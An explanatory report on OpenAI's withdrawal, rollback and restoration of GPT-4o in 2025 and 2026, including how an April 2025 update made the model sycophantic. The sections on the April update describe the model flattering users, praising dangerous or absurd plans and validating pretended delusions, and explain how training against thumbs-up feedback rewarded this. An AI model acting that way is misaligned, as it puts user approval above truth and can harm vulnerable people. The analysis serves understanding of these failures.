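# The removal and return of GPT-4o in 2025, and what it shows about withdrawing widely used AI models

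## What was GPT-4o, and what does it mean to withdraw an AI model?

GPT-4o is a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to reply to what people type or say to it. The American company OpenAI released it on 13 May 2024 and used it for more than a year as the main model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. Paying users protested, and within about a day OpenAI promised to give them the model back. It then retired GPT-4o from the app on 13 February 2026. Some users had built their work around the model, and others treated it as a friend or partner. A campaign to save it, #keep4o, was still going in October 2026. The episode raises the broader question of how freely a company can withdraw an AI model that many people use.

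The "o" in GPT-4o stands for "omni". OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) describes a model that takes in any mix of text, audio, images and video and produces text, audio and images. The model answered speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about the pace of human conversation. It only matched GPT-4 Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model, on English text and code, so its improvements were mostly in voice, images and other languages. It was also available to free users, and OpenAI's *Spring Update* (2024) presented the launch as a way to give them more of ChatGPT's capabilities.

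GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for a long time by industry standards. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, counted 641 days from its release to its retirement, including the short gap in August 2025. It was the default model for 451 days, from its release to the arrival of GPT-5. Apart from the original ChatGPT model, no other model had been the default for as long when Wu wrote.

### One name, several models

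ChatGPT is an app in which OpenAI decides which models to offer. The API is a separate, paid interface through which developers' own programs call a model. A firm that runs a customer-service tool on GPT-4o uses the API, and its staff may never open ChatGPT. OpenAI can remove a model from one and keep it in the other. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it added that nothing would change in the API "at this time".

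In the ChatGPT app, the default model answers anyone who has not chosen another from the model picker menu. GPT-4o was the default until August 2025. After its return, it was available only to paying users, who had to select it. From September 2025, ChatGPT could send sensitive or emotional messages to a different model whatever the user had picked, a practice engineers call routing.

GPT-4o also changed while keeping the same name, so someone who chatted with it in June 2024 and again in June 2025 was talking to two rather different models. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list at least six updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT between August 2024 and April 2025. OpenAI could say little more about the August 2024 update than that users tended to prefer it, and admitted that describing exactly how the responses had changed was still a research problem. The January 2025 update moved the end of the model's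 training data from November 2023 to June 2024 and made it use emoji more freely. The March update was meant to make it "more intuitive, creative, and collaborative".

Developers who need consistent behavior can avoid this by calling a snapshot, a fixed version with a date in its name, such as "gpt-4o-2024-05-13". OpenAI also offered "chatgpt-4o-latest", which pointed to a recent ChatGPT version that OpenAI kept updating. In March 2025 the company planned to turn the newest version into a dated snapshot within weeks. Wu found that it still had not done so well over a year later, and that the most recent snapshot dated from November 2024.

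The protesters of August 2025 were therefore defending a version of GPT-4o of which no fixed copy was publicly available. Anyone who now tests the November 2024 snapshot to learn how that version behaved is testing a closely related version.

### Four acts that go by one name

Withdrawal means taking a model, or a version of one, away from users for any reason. It covers at least four acts, which differ a good deal in who notices them and whether the developer can reverse them.

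The mildest form of withdrawal is a rollback, in which the developer replaces a version of a model with an earlier version of the same model. The name stays in the menu and only the behaviour changes. OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o on 29 April 2025, reversing an update it had announced four days earlier. In June 2025 it also rolled back o4-mini, one of its smaller models, after automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content. Users keep access to the model after a rollback, but those who liked the newer version lose it.

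Removing a model from an app is more visible. OpenAI took GPT-4o out of ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and, according to Sources' *OpenAI’s 4o Valentine’s breakup*, reversed the decision within 24 hours. It removed the model again on 13 February 2026 and did not reverse that decision. The first removal came more than three months after GPT-4o's April 2025 rollback, and the two events had little in common apart from the model's name.

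Even the final removal was only partial. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o until 3 April 2026 in Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular tasks. ChatGPT's voice and image features stayed the same because they ran on separate models with a similar base.

OpenAI ends API access separately, one version at a time. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists the shutdown of "chatgpt-4o-latest" on 17 February 2026, four days after the model left the app, and of the original May 2024 snapshot on 23 October 2026. The last two snapshots, from August and November 2024, are due to shut down on 14 January 2027 under OpenAI's latest schedule, so developers can still call both in December 2026. The headline of VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model* described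 the end of "chatgpt-4o-latest" as the end of GPT-4o in the API, although dated snapshots would remain available for many months.

The last act is deleting the weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. OpenAI can reverse everything described so far as long as it keeps the weights, because whoever holds them can run the model. Deleting every copy would be permanent. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has deleted GPT-4o's weights, but it has not promised to keep them. In July 2026, a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked OpenAI for the weights of the March 2025 version or, failing that, a public promise not to delete them. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet also known as QbitAI, reported in October that OpenAI had not replied.

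AI companies have made such promises before. When OpenAI retired the older GPT-4 in 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would keep the model's weights on "a special hard drive" for future historians, according to TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4*. Anthropic, a rival that makes the Claude models, has gone further by committing to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists.

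All of this assumes that the developer alone holds the weights. On 5 August 2025, two days before it removed GPT-4o, OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose weights anyone could download. OpenAI can stop distributing them, but it cannot recall copies that people already have.

OpenAI adds to the confusion by using "deprecated" in two senses. In its API documentation, a deprecated model still works but has an announced end date, whereas on its help page for ChatGPT users, GPT-4o was "deprecated" on the day it disappeared. "Retirement" is a less ambiguous word for the end of access to a model in a given product.

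### Sycophancy, dependence and attachment

Sycophancy, a term that comes up constantly in arguments about GPT-4o, is a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. According to 量子位, the version that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025 applauded plainly dangerous decisions that users described to it.

The other two terms describe the users. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied posts from the first days of the protest and found two kinds of investment in the model. Instrumental dependence is reliance on a model because work or routines have come to depend on how it behaves. One user who treated GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business called its sudden removal "a huge blow to business". Part of the loss is the months of work people had put into learning the model's quirks and finding prompts that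 suited it, which a more capable replacement does not restore.

Relational attachment is an emotional bond with a model that the user treats as a companion, friend or partner. One user, who had named the chatbot Rui, wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," and felt that the same app with a different model was someone else.

The same person can have both, and neither implies sycophancy. Users might grow fond of a model that often disagrees with them, and a model might flatter people who feel nothing for it. It takes evidence, not just definitions, to establish whether GPT-4o's flattery helped produce the attachment.

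### Why it matters whether a developer can take a model back

Some current thinking on AI safety relies on if-then commitments, in which a developer promises to take a specific protective step if a model turns out to have a specific dangerous ability or to cause a specific harm. For example, a developer might promise to stop offering a model that gives real help to someone building a biological weapon.

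The promise is easiest to keep before release, when nobody outside the company relies on the model. But testers can miss dangers, and users may use a model in ways its developer never tried. If a danger is discovered only after release, the promise may require the developer to restrict a model already in daily use, which assumes the developer is able to do so. The demand to restrict a model may also come from outside the company. According to *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026), the US government suspended access to Anthropic's most capable models for some weeks in June 2026 on national-security grounds.

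The GPT-4o case is indirect evidence on that assumption. When OpenAI announced the final retirement, it cited improvements in its newer models and low use of GPT-4o, and did not mention a dangerous ability. Users might well respond differently if a company told them a model was unsafe. Still, much the same people would lose something in either case, and they could penalize the company for its decision in most of the same ways.

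Some obstacles to withdrawing a model are contractual, such as the notice a developer has agreed to give its customers. OpenAI's published API policy gives a rough idea of these terms. It sets a minimum of six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, while preview models may get as little as two weeks. If safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, OpenAI reserves the right to move sooner and promises only as much notice as it reasonably can give. The ordinary minimum may also be less firm than it appears, since the last two GPT-4o snapshots are getting three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027, and OpenAI gives no reason in its schedule for the shorter period.

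A practical limit is a pressure other than a contract or a law that makes a model harder to withdraw, such as protest, lost revenue, or harm to people who depend on the model. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* lists "costs to users who value particular models" among the downsides of retiring models.

The pressures also overlap, as they did for Brandie, a 49-year-old teacher in Texas whose reaction to losing GPT-4o was described in Sources. She cried, moved the memories of her chatbot companion, Daniel, to Anthropic's Claude, cancelled her $20 monthly OpenAI subscription and paid $130 for Anthropic's top plan. OpenAI lost a customer to a competitor because of a change that Brandie experienced as a bereavement.

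The case of GPT-4o concerns practical limits on withdrawing a model. In August 2025, OpenAI decided to restore GPT-4o a day after withdrawing it. The company said it did so after feedback from some paying users, who wanted more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. It did not mention a contract requiring it to restore the model. A company can have the right to withdraw a model and still decide to bring it back when users object.

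| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| 29 April 2025 | OpenAI rolls back an update to GPT-4o |
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI launches GPT-5 and removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| By 8 August 2025 | OpenAI promises GPT-4o back to paying users |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| 14 January 2027 | Scheduled end of the last GPT-4o snapshots in the API |

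## Why could OpenAI undo the April 2025 update within days?

OpenAI could undo the late April 2025 update to GPT-4o within five days because hardly anyone had come to rely on the new version, and the previous one was ready to replace it. The update had made the model flatter people so heavily that many found it ridiculous, and users demanded that OpenAI withdraw it. This was a little over three months before users fought to get GPT-4o back. The previous version, which OpenAI kept, was also sycophantic.

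### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began sending the update to ChatGPT users on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Complaints started at once. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reported that one user jokingly pitched a cafe serving soggy cereal, and the chatbot answered that the idea had potential. VentureBeat (2025) described a Reddit post in which ChatGPT said a joke product, excrement on a stick, was genius and suggested putting $30,000 into it. The model also praised the clarity of a user who was pretending to have paranoid delusions.

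The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.’ Here’s why* (2025) dates Altman's first reply to 25 April, the day the rollout finished, when he agreed with an X user that the model felt "very yes-man like lately" and promised a fix. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended.

Late on Sunday night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began replacing the updated model with the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. On Tuesday 29 April it announced that it had removed the update.

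The Sunday change was a stopgap. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt from before and after the fix. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the earlier version contained an instruction to "match the user's vibe", which the later one replaced with an instruction to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, also said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects.

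Changing the prompt was not enough because the update also included new weights, as Lambert (2025) pointed out in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, a specialist's analysis of the episode. The former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin argued, in remarks reported by The Decoder (2025), that once training has made a model sycophantic, the habit is in the weights and an instruction cannot simply switch it off. OpenAI therefore needed a different set of weights, which it already had.

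### How training came to reward flattery

A language model first learns to predict text. OpenAI then turns it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. In the first stage of post-training, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate a large set of ideal responses written by people or existing models.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and the training system scores each one. It then adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The score combines several reward signals, which may reflect whether the response is correct, whether it is safe, whether it follows OpenAI's Model Spec (a public document on how its models should behave), and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, and the weights strongly influence how the trained model behaves.

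The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had reason to expect this to be useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

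An illustrative example, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user approval. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval has weight *w* and the primary signal has the rest, the totals are:

- frank: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*
- flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

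The two are equal when 0.7*w* = 0.2, so the flattering answer wins once approval has more than about 29% of the weight.

| Weight on approval | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.72 |

In this example, the flattering answer can win even if nobody wants flattery. The primary signal scores the frank answer higher throughout, but the frank answer still loses at 30%. The margin there is tiny, but training repeats the comparison over a great many prompts and keeps moving the model in the same direction.

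The example also suggests why each change might have looked fine when tested separately. Suppose two changes each add 15 percentage points to the effective weight of approval, which starts at zero. With either change alone, the frank answer still ranks higher, but with both, the flattering answer does. OpenAI similarly reported that each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own.

Lambert quoted John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thought that sycophancy probably arises when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer. ChatGPT users do both when they use its rating buttons. Someone rating feedback on their own business plan has a stake in the plan that a stranger would not, which may make them more likely to approve of flattery.

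Lambert also guessed that OpenAI had trained a separate reward model to predict whether a user would click thumbs-up, and had then trained GPT-4o to score well on those predictions. Such reward models are imperfect, and a model trained against one for long enough tends to produce answers that score well whether or not they are good. Engineers call this over-optimisation. OpenAI has not confirmed Lambert's guess, but it fits the company's description.

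It is less clear whether using this feedback was new. The software developer Simon Willison, in a 2025 commentary also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was surprised that OpenAI seemed not to have used the data this way before, despite collecting it for a couple of years. But in its short explanation of 29 April, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI described thumbs-up data as a normal part of how it teaches its models, and blamed the update's excessive focus on short-term feedback. The change may have been more in how much weight OpenAI gave the feedback than in which data it used. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the staff who examined the update similarly concluded that training had relied too heavily on exchanges that users liked.

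### Why the review let it through

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it, but none of the tests required before deployment measured sycophancy. Its offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered maths, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly checked whether a malicious user could get the model to do harm, while sycophancy mainly hurts users who mean no harm. OpenAI was also researching emotional reliance, but had not yet made that work part of the release process.

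It was odd that OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, since it had already written in its Model Spec that its models should not be sycophantic. Anthropic had built a test for the behaviour in 2022.

OpenAI also ran an A/B test of the update, giving it to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The users who had the update liked it. But OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-up clicks, and the test partly counted those clicks. A model trained to please users will do well on such a test, so the good result was less reassuring than it seemed.

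Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who spoke to more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reported more details of that test. Engineers had made many candidate versions of GPT-4o and narrowed them to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH stood out in A/B testing. Four employees said that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the team that ran ChatGPT considered the rate of returning users an important measure.

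The remaining check was the "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how its responses feel. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH was off. Its responses did too much to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly, but OpenAI released it anyway.

The company admitted as much in its longer post, which called the decision to launch "the wrong call". According to OpenAI, its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Some testers worried more about tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. But three employees told the New York Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy specifically. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never made it into the formal test results. Even so, overruling people who had correctly identified the problem would be a more serious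 mistake than overruling testers who felt a vague unease.

Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks. Lambert was more forgiving, because a lab may check hundreds of signals before a release and researchers make their careers by improving things they can measure, so it is easy to discount a few colleagues with a bad feeling.

Lambert also rejected a popular theory that OpenAI had made the model sycophantic on purpose to keep people using it, and reported that the people who train model behaviour at the leading labs were not remotely thinking about user retention. The New York Times reporting six months later complicates this claim without refuting it. The people who trained the model may not have thought about retention at all, but the most flattering candidate model can still win if their colleagues choose partly by how often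 users return.

OpenAI's existing safety tests did not check for flattery, so more time for them would probably not have caught HH. This is a problem for another explanation, that OpenAI had become careless about safety in general. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, lists departures of safety staff and a reported cut in safety testing time earlier that April, which may reflect the company's priorities.

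### The version OpenAI went back to

The rollback restored a version from 27 March that staff called GG. OpenAI told users that this version had "more balanced" behaviour, which was surely true compared with HH, the April update. But in a post on 27 April, quoted by Fortune, Altman had complained about "the last couple of GPT-4o updates", which would include GG, the update before HH. He said they had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though with "some very good parts".

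OpenAI could have restored a version older than GG, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that it chose not to because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. The update before GG in OpenAI's release notes dates from 29 January. According to the notes, GG wrote cleaner code for web pages, produced programs that ran more reliably and handled complicated instructions better. These improvements were in the same set of weights as GG's personality, so OpenAI could not go back to an earlier version to remove the flattery without also losing the coding gains.

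The trouble may have started even before GG. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. GG was available for only the last five days of that month, so some of those emails probably concerned an older version.

Later figures support the view that sycophancy remained a problem after the rollback. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report released with the model, gives sycophancy scores on test conversations chosen because they might provoke a bad response. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, and GPT-5's fast model, which replaced it, scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early tests on real traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common with the new model among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI did not publish a score for HH or for anything before GG, so there is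 no way to tell how much of the problem the rollback removed.

OpenAI adjusted GG's system prompt, but said in the same report that prompts have a more limited effect than post-training. Joanne Jang, then head of Model Behavior, had called them too blunt a tool for teaching a model to disagree gracefully. The release notes list no later retraining of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, only a change in May to its instructions about generating images. So the GPT-4o that people lost in August 2025 was most likely GG with a revised prompt.

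### What made this withdrawal easy

OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model in roughly a day while about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so the number of users was not in itself an obstacle.

OpenAI could undo the update quickly partly because the most vocal users wanted it to. They had spent the weekend posting screenshots and asking for a fix, so withdrawing the update earned the company goodwill. They complained because the flattery was so blatant. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, remarked that people were talking about sycophancy only because GPT-4o was "really, really bad" at it. Subtler flattery might have drawn no complaints, and OpenAI had no test that would have detected it.

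Not every user welcomed the rollback. According to VentureBeat, Jang said in a Reddit question session just afterwards that some had enjoyed HH's outgoing, emoji-rich personality and found it useful for brainstorming and design. The A/B results suggest that there were many such users. But they had used the new version for only a few days, too short a time to build a business process or a friendship around it.

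GG was also a familiar version to go back to. It had been the default for four weeks, and OpenAI knew that it ran reliably at full scale. It appeared in the app under the same name, so users didn't have to learn a new product or move their work.

The o4-mini rollback of June 2025 fits the pattern, since that version was also less than a week old and OpenAI could return to its predecessor. Monitoring prompted the rollback, so a reversal does not require a public outcry when the other conditions hold.

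GG is the more revealing comparison, because OpenAI knew it had a similar fault and could have gone back to an older version. But doing so would have removed improvements that the company valued and that users had enjoyed for a month, and few people were demanding it. OpenAI withdrew the April update, which was easier to give up, but kept GG and tried to manage its fault with a prompt.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

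The most important promise in OpenAI's two posts was to treat problems of behaviour and personality as "launch-blocking", like other safety risks. The company committed to stopping a launch based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even if A/B results looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, let users choose among several default personalities, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

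At the end of July 2025, Georgetown Law found that OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them. The first substantial evidence of the fixes came a week later with GPT-5. OpenAI now reported a sycophancy score and used it as a reward signal in training, so flattery directly lowered a response's reward. Later in August, OpenAI made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update* reports that, according to the company, internal tests found no rise in sycophancy. Outsiders could not verify this, but OpenAI had no such test to cite in April.

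In October 2025, after working with more than 170 mental health experts, OpenAI published results from new sets of test conversations. By November it had added tests for emotional reliance and for signs of delusion or mania to its standard review before release. It also kept its promise about personalities, and users can now choose a style and adjust the model's warmth in the settings.

OpenAI has been less consistent in keeping its promise of fuller release notes. It disclosed the o4-mini rollback and listed known limitations with a voice update the next day. But its notes on several updates to the default model in 2026 describe only improvements. In one from May 2026, OpenAI says that responses are easier to read and more natural in everyday conversation, which is not much more informative than the notes it had apologised for a year earlier.

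The promise to block launches is the hardest to assess, and two later releases give some reason to doubt it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that a more conversational model did slightly worse than the previous month's version in offline tests of both mental health and emotional reliance. OpenAI released it, noting that it still did better than the August version and that early data from real use was inconclusive.

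OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, reports the more serious case. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations, the share of responses about self-harm that broke OpenAI's rules rose from about 3% with the previous default model to about 10% with GPT-5.6 Sol, the new model for paying users. The increase was statistically significant, though Sol still did better than the version from May. OpenAI went ahead with the release because its online experiments had shown no increase in bad responses, and said it would investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results.

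As in April 2025, good results from live users outweighed a warning from elsewhere. The evidence was better this time, because the online experiments tested for harmful responses and not just user satisfaction. But "launch-blocking" evidently does not mean that a significant decline on a behaviour test stops a launch. Neither system card has a section on sycophancy, so outsiders cannot use them to follow the score that OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. Outsiders also cannot learn from system cards whether a behaviour problem has ever stopped a launch, because OpenAI publishes them only for models that it releases.

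## Why did OpenAI remove GPT-4o in August 2025 and bring it back so fast?

OpenAI removed GPT-4o on 7 August 2025 because it wanted ChatGPT to choose a suitable model for each question, so that users no longer had to. It gave no safety reason. A day later it promised to bring the model back for subscribers because it had underestimated how many of them cared which model they used. It could restore GPT-4o within days because the model was still running for developers and business customers. Fear of cancellations may also have influenced the decision, but there is little evidence for that.

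### One system in place of a menu

In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT subscribers had to choose between models with names like GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. Altman called this menu a "very confusing mess" when he briefed journalists on the GPT-5 launch (Goldman, 2025, *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*).

OpenAI designed GPT-5 so that users wouldn't have to pick a model from a menu. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a fast model that answers most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that picks between them. The router chooses based on the type of conversation, its difficulty, the tools needed and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". When users reach their usage limit, smaller versions of the models answer instead.

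OpenAI removed the older models from ChatGPT at the same time. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) quotes release notes that list eight of them, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3. If someone reopened an old GPT-4o conversation, GPT-5 would answer. OpenAI allowed no transition period, so people lost the old models as soon as their account received GPT-5. Developers could still use them through the API.

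OpenAI could have given notice before removing GPT-4o, as it did for a smaller change on the same day. Its *ChatGPT release notes* for 7 August announced that Standard Voice Mode, an older way of talking to ChatGPT aloud, would be retired in 30 days. In September, after some users objected, OpenAI postponed that retirement as well.

OpenAI also exempted many customers from the immediate removal. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the journalist Alex Heath in a podcast interview for The Verge, *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, that OpenAI had been "very, very adamant" about keeping the old models in its $200-a-month Pro plan. According to a guide for workplace customers, also titled *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), Team plan users had another 60 days with GPT-4o, and custom GPTs kept their existing model for the same period. Enterprise customers were not due to get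 GPT-5 until the following week, when their administrators could switch the older models back on.

So the people who lost GPT-4o overnight were free users and subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan.

| Plan or product | GPT-4o on 7 August | GPT-4o by 12 August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free | Removed | Still removed |
| Plus | Removed | Restored |
| Pro | Available | Available |
| Team | Available for 60 days | Available |
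| Enterprise | Available | Available |
| API | Available | Available |

### Simplicity, cost and safety

Turley said OpenAI removed GPT-4o to make ChatGPT simpler. The average user found it "really cognitively overwhelming" to work out which model to use for which question, he said, and people came to ChatGPT for "a product, not a set of models". Heath reports in *ChatGPT won’t remove old models without warning after GPT-5 backlash* that the vast majority of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users only ever used the default. Willison, who otherwise criticised the sudden removal, agreed that the menu of models had been bad design. The many people who stayed with GPT-4o had missed a year of improvements in OpenAI's other models.

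That is a good reason to change the default, but a weaker one for taking GPT-4o away from people who had deliberately chosen it, since an extra option in the settings would hardly affect people who never open them. Turley admired how Apple's macOS stays simple for most people while letting experts change almost anything. He said OpenAI had tried to do something similar by leaving the old models in the Pro plan, and that "the miss" was not realising how many power users were on cheaper plans.

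Turley told Heath that the removal "definitely wasn't a cost thing," though later in the interview he accepted that serving old models costs something. OpenAI was also short of computing power. A week after the launch, Altman told reporters that the company had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the capacity to offer them, as Roytburg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*. Retiring old models would have freed some computing power, whether or not that was the main motive.

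Doug, Patel and colleagues (2025) at the research firm SemiAnalysis suggested a different commercial motive. In *GPT-5 Set the Stage for Ad Monetization and the SuperApp*, they argued that the release was really aimed at ChatGPT's free users, from whom OpenAI hoped to earn money indirectly. OpenAI did begin testing advertisements on its free and cheapest plans in February 2026. But it could earn money from free users without taking a model away from paying ones, so this theory explains the router better than it explains the removal of GPT-4o.

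In its launch announcement, OpenAI presented GPT-5's lower sycophancy as an improvement, not as a reason to withdraw GPT-4o. It had evidence for a safety argument. It had measured much less sycophancy in GPT-5 than in GPT-4o, and in a post shortly before the launch, quoted by Willison, it had admitted to instances in which GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency". Turley said of GPT-4o that he would "love to keep it around" unless a major reason to retire it emerged, which suggests that he did not consider it unsafe.

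The protesters of August 2025 therefore overturned a decision about product design, not a safety measure.

### From the launch to the full return

Complaints filled ChatGPT's main forum on Reddit almost as soon as GPT-5 appeared on 7 August. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Other users complained of broken workflows, or suspected that GPT-5's router was sending their questions to cheaper models.

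On Friday, Altman wrote on X that the router, which he called the "autoswitcher", had been down for part of the launch day, and that GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber" as a result (reproduced in Willison, 2025). OpenAI was also adjusting how the system chose between models so that users would get a suitable one more often.

Altman and his colleagues held a question-and-answer session on Reddit that Friday to discuss GPT-5, but much of it turned into appeals for GPT-4o. One user wrote that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". TechRadar's *'We hear you'* records Altman's reply: "what an…evocative image. ok we hear you on 4o, working on something now." He told someone who wanted both GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that OpenAI was looking into it.

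Shortly before noon in California, Sam Altman committed to bringing GPT-4o back for Plus users and said OpenAI would "watch usage to determine how long to support it". This was about a day after the launch of GPT-5, which OpenAI had not yet finished rolling out to everyone.

Plus subscribers got GPT-4o back over the weekend through a setting called "show legacy models". On Sunday, Altman also announced an increase in their weekly limit for GPT-5's reasoning model from 200 messages to 3,000, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Plus Users Get Access To More Legacy Models* (2025).

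On 11 August, according to Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy*, Altman published a long post about the backlash. He wrote that attachment to particular AI models felt "different and stronger" than attachment to earlier technology. He called it a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that people "depended on in their workflows", but he was more ambivalent about emotional reliance. He worried about users who feel better after talking to ChatGPT but don't notice it leading them away from their long-term well-being.

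On 12 August, OpenAI restored GPT-4o to the model picker by default for all paying users. Altman wrote, "If we ever do deprecate it, we will give plenty of notice." A new switch also made o3, GPT-4.1 and some other models available.

Turley told Heath the same day that OpenAI had set no date for retiring GPT-4o and that users would get a "heads-up" if it ever did. Business customers and developers already had that assurance. Neither Turley nor Altman said how long the notice would be, so it was unclear what OpenAI meant by "plenty" until it retired the model in February 2026. Platformer proposed at least several months' notice for any large language model, except where there is a risk of catastrophic harm.

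### What OpenAI did not reverse

Free users did not get GPT-4o back. Turley put the number of subscribers at about 20 million, so roughly 97% of weekly ChatGPT users were not paying for it. (Some reports that week gave 5 million, which covers only business users.) Most free users had probably never thought about which model they were using, but those who had grown attached to GPT-4o now had to pay $20 a month to talk to it. Windows Central wrote that this left "a lot of vulnerable users in the lurch".

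Free users also had low priority in Altman's plan for allocating scarce computing power. He said OpenAI would first give paying ChatGPT users more usage than they had before GPT-5, then meet existing customers' demand for the API, and then improve the free service.

GPT-5 also remained the default. OpenAI kept the router, but paying users could now override it by choosing "Auto", "Fast" or "Thinking". Free users had automatic switching until December 2025, when OpenAI removed it for them and let them select the reasoning model by hand. OpenAI said this was "to maximize choice", which was close to what the protesters had asked for in August.

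### Why it gave way so quickly

Subscription cancellations are the obvious explanation for GPT-4o's quick return, but nobody outside OpenAI could tell how many people had cancelled or how many resubscribed when the model came back. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that several people in the Reddit session said they had cancelled in protest. OpenAI gave no figure for lost subscribers in its announcements that week, and Altman and Turley talked about growth instead.

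Their evidence of growth doesn't rule out an unusual number of Plus cancellations either. Turley said that ChatGPT's usage was rising, but most of that usage came from free users, who had no subscription to cancel. At an on-the-record dinner with reporters on 14 August, Altman said that API revenue had roughly doubled within 48 hours of the launch, according to Platformer's *My dinner with Altman*. That revenue came from developers, most of whom were building on the new model, and GPT-4o had never been removed from the API.

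If 1% of 20 million subscribers had cancelled a $20 monthly plan, OpenAI would have lost about $4 million a month, or $48 million a year. That is about a quarter of one percent of the $20 billion annual revenue rate the company expected to pass by the end of 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). The 1% is hypothetical, and actual cancellations might have been higher or might have grown, but a $48 million loss would not have forced OpenAI to act within a day.

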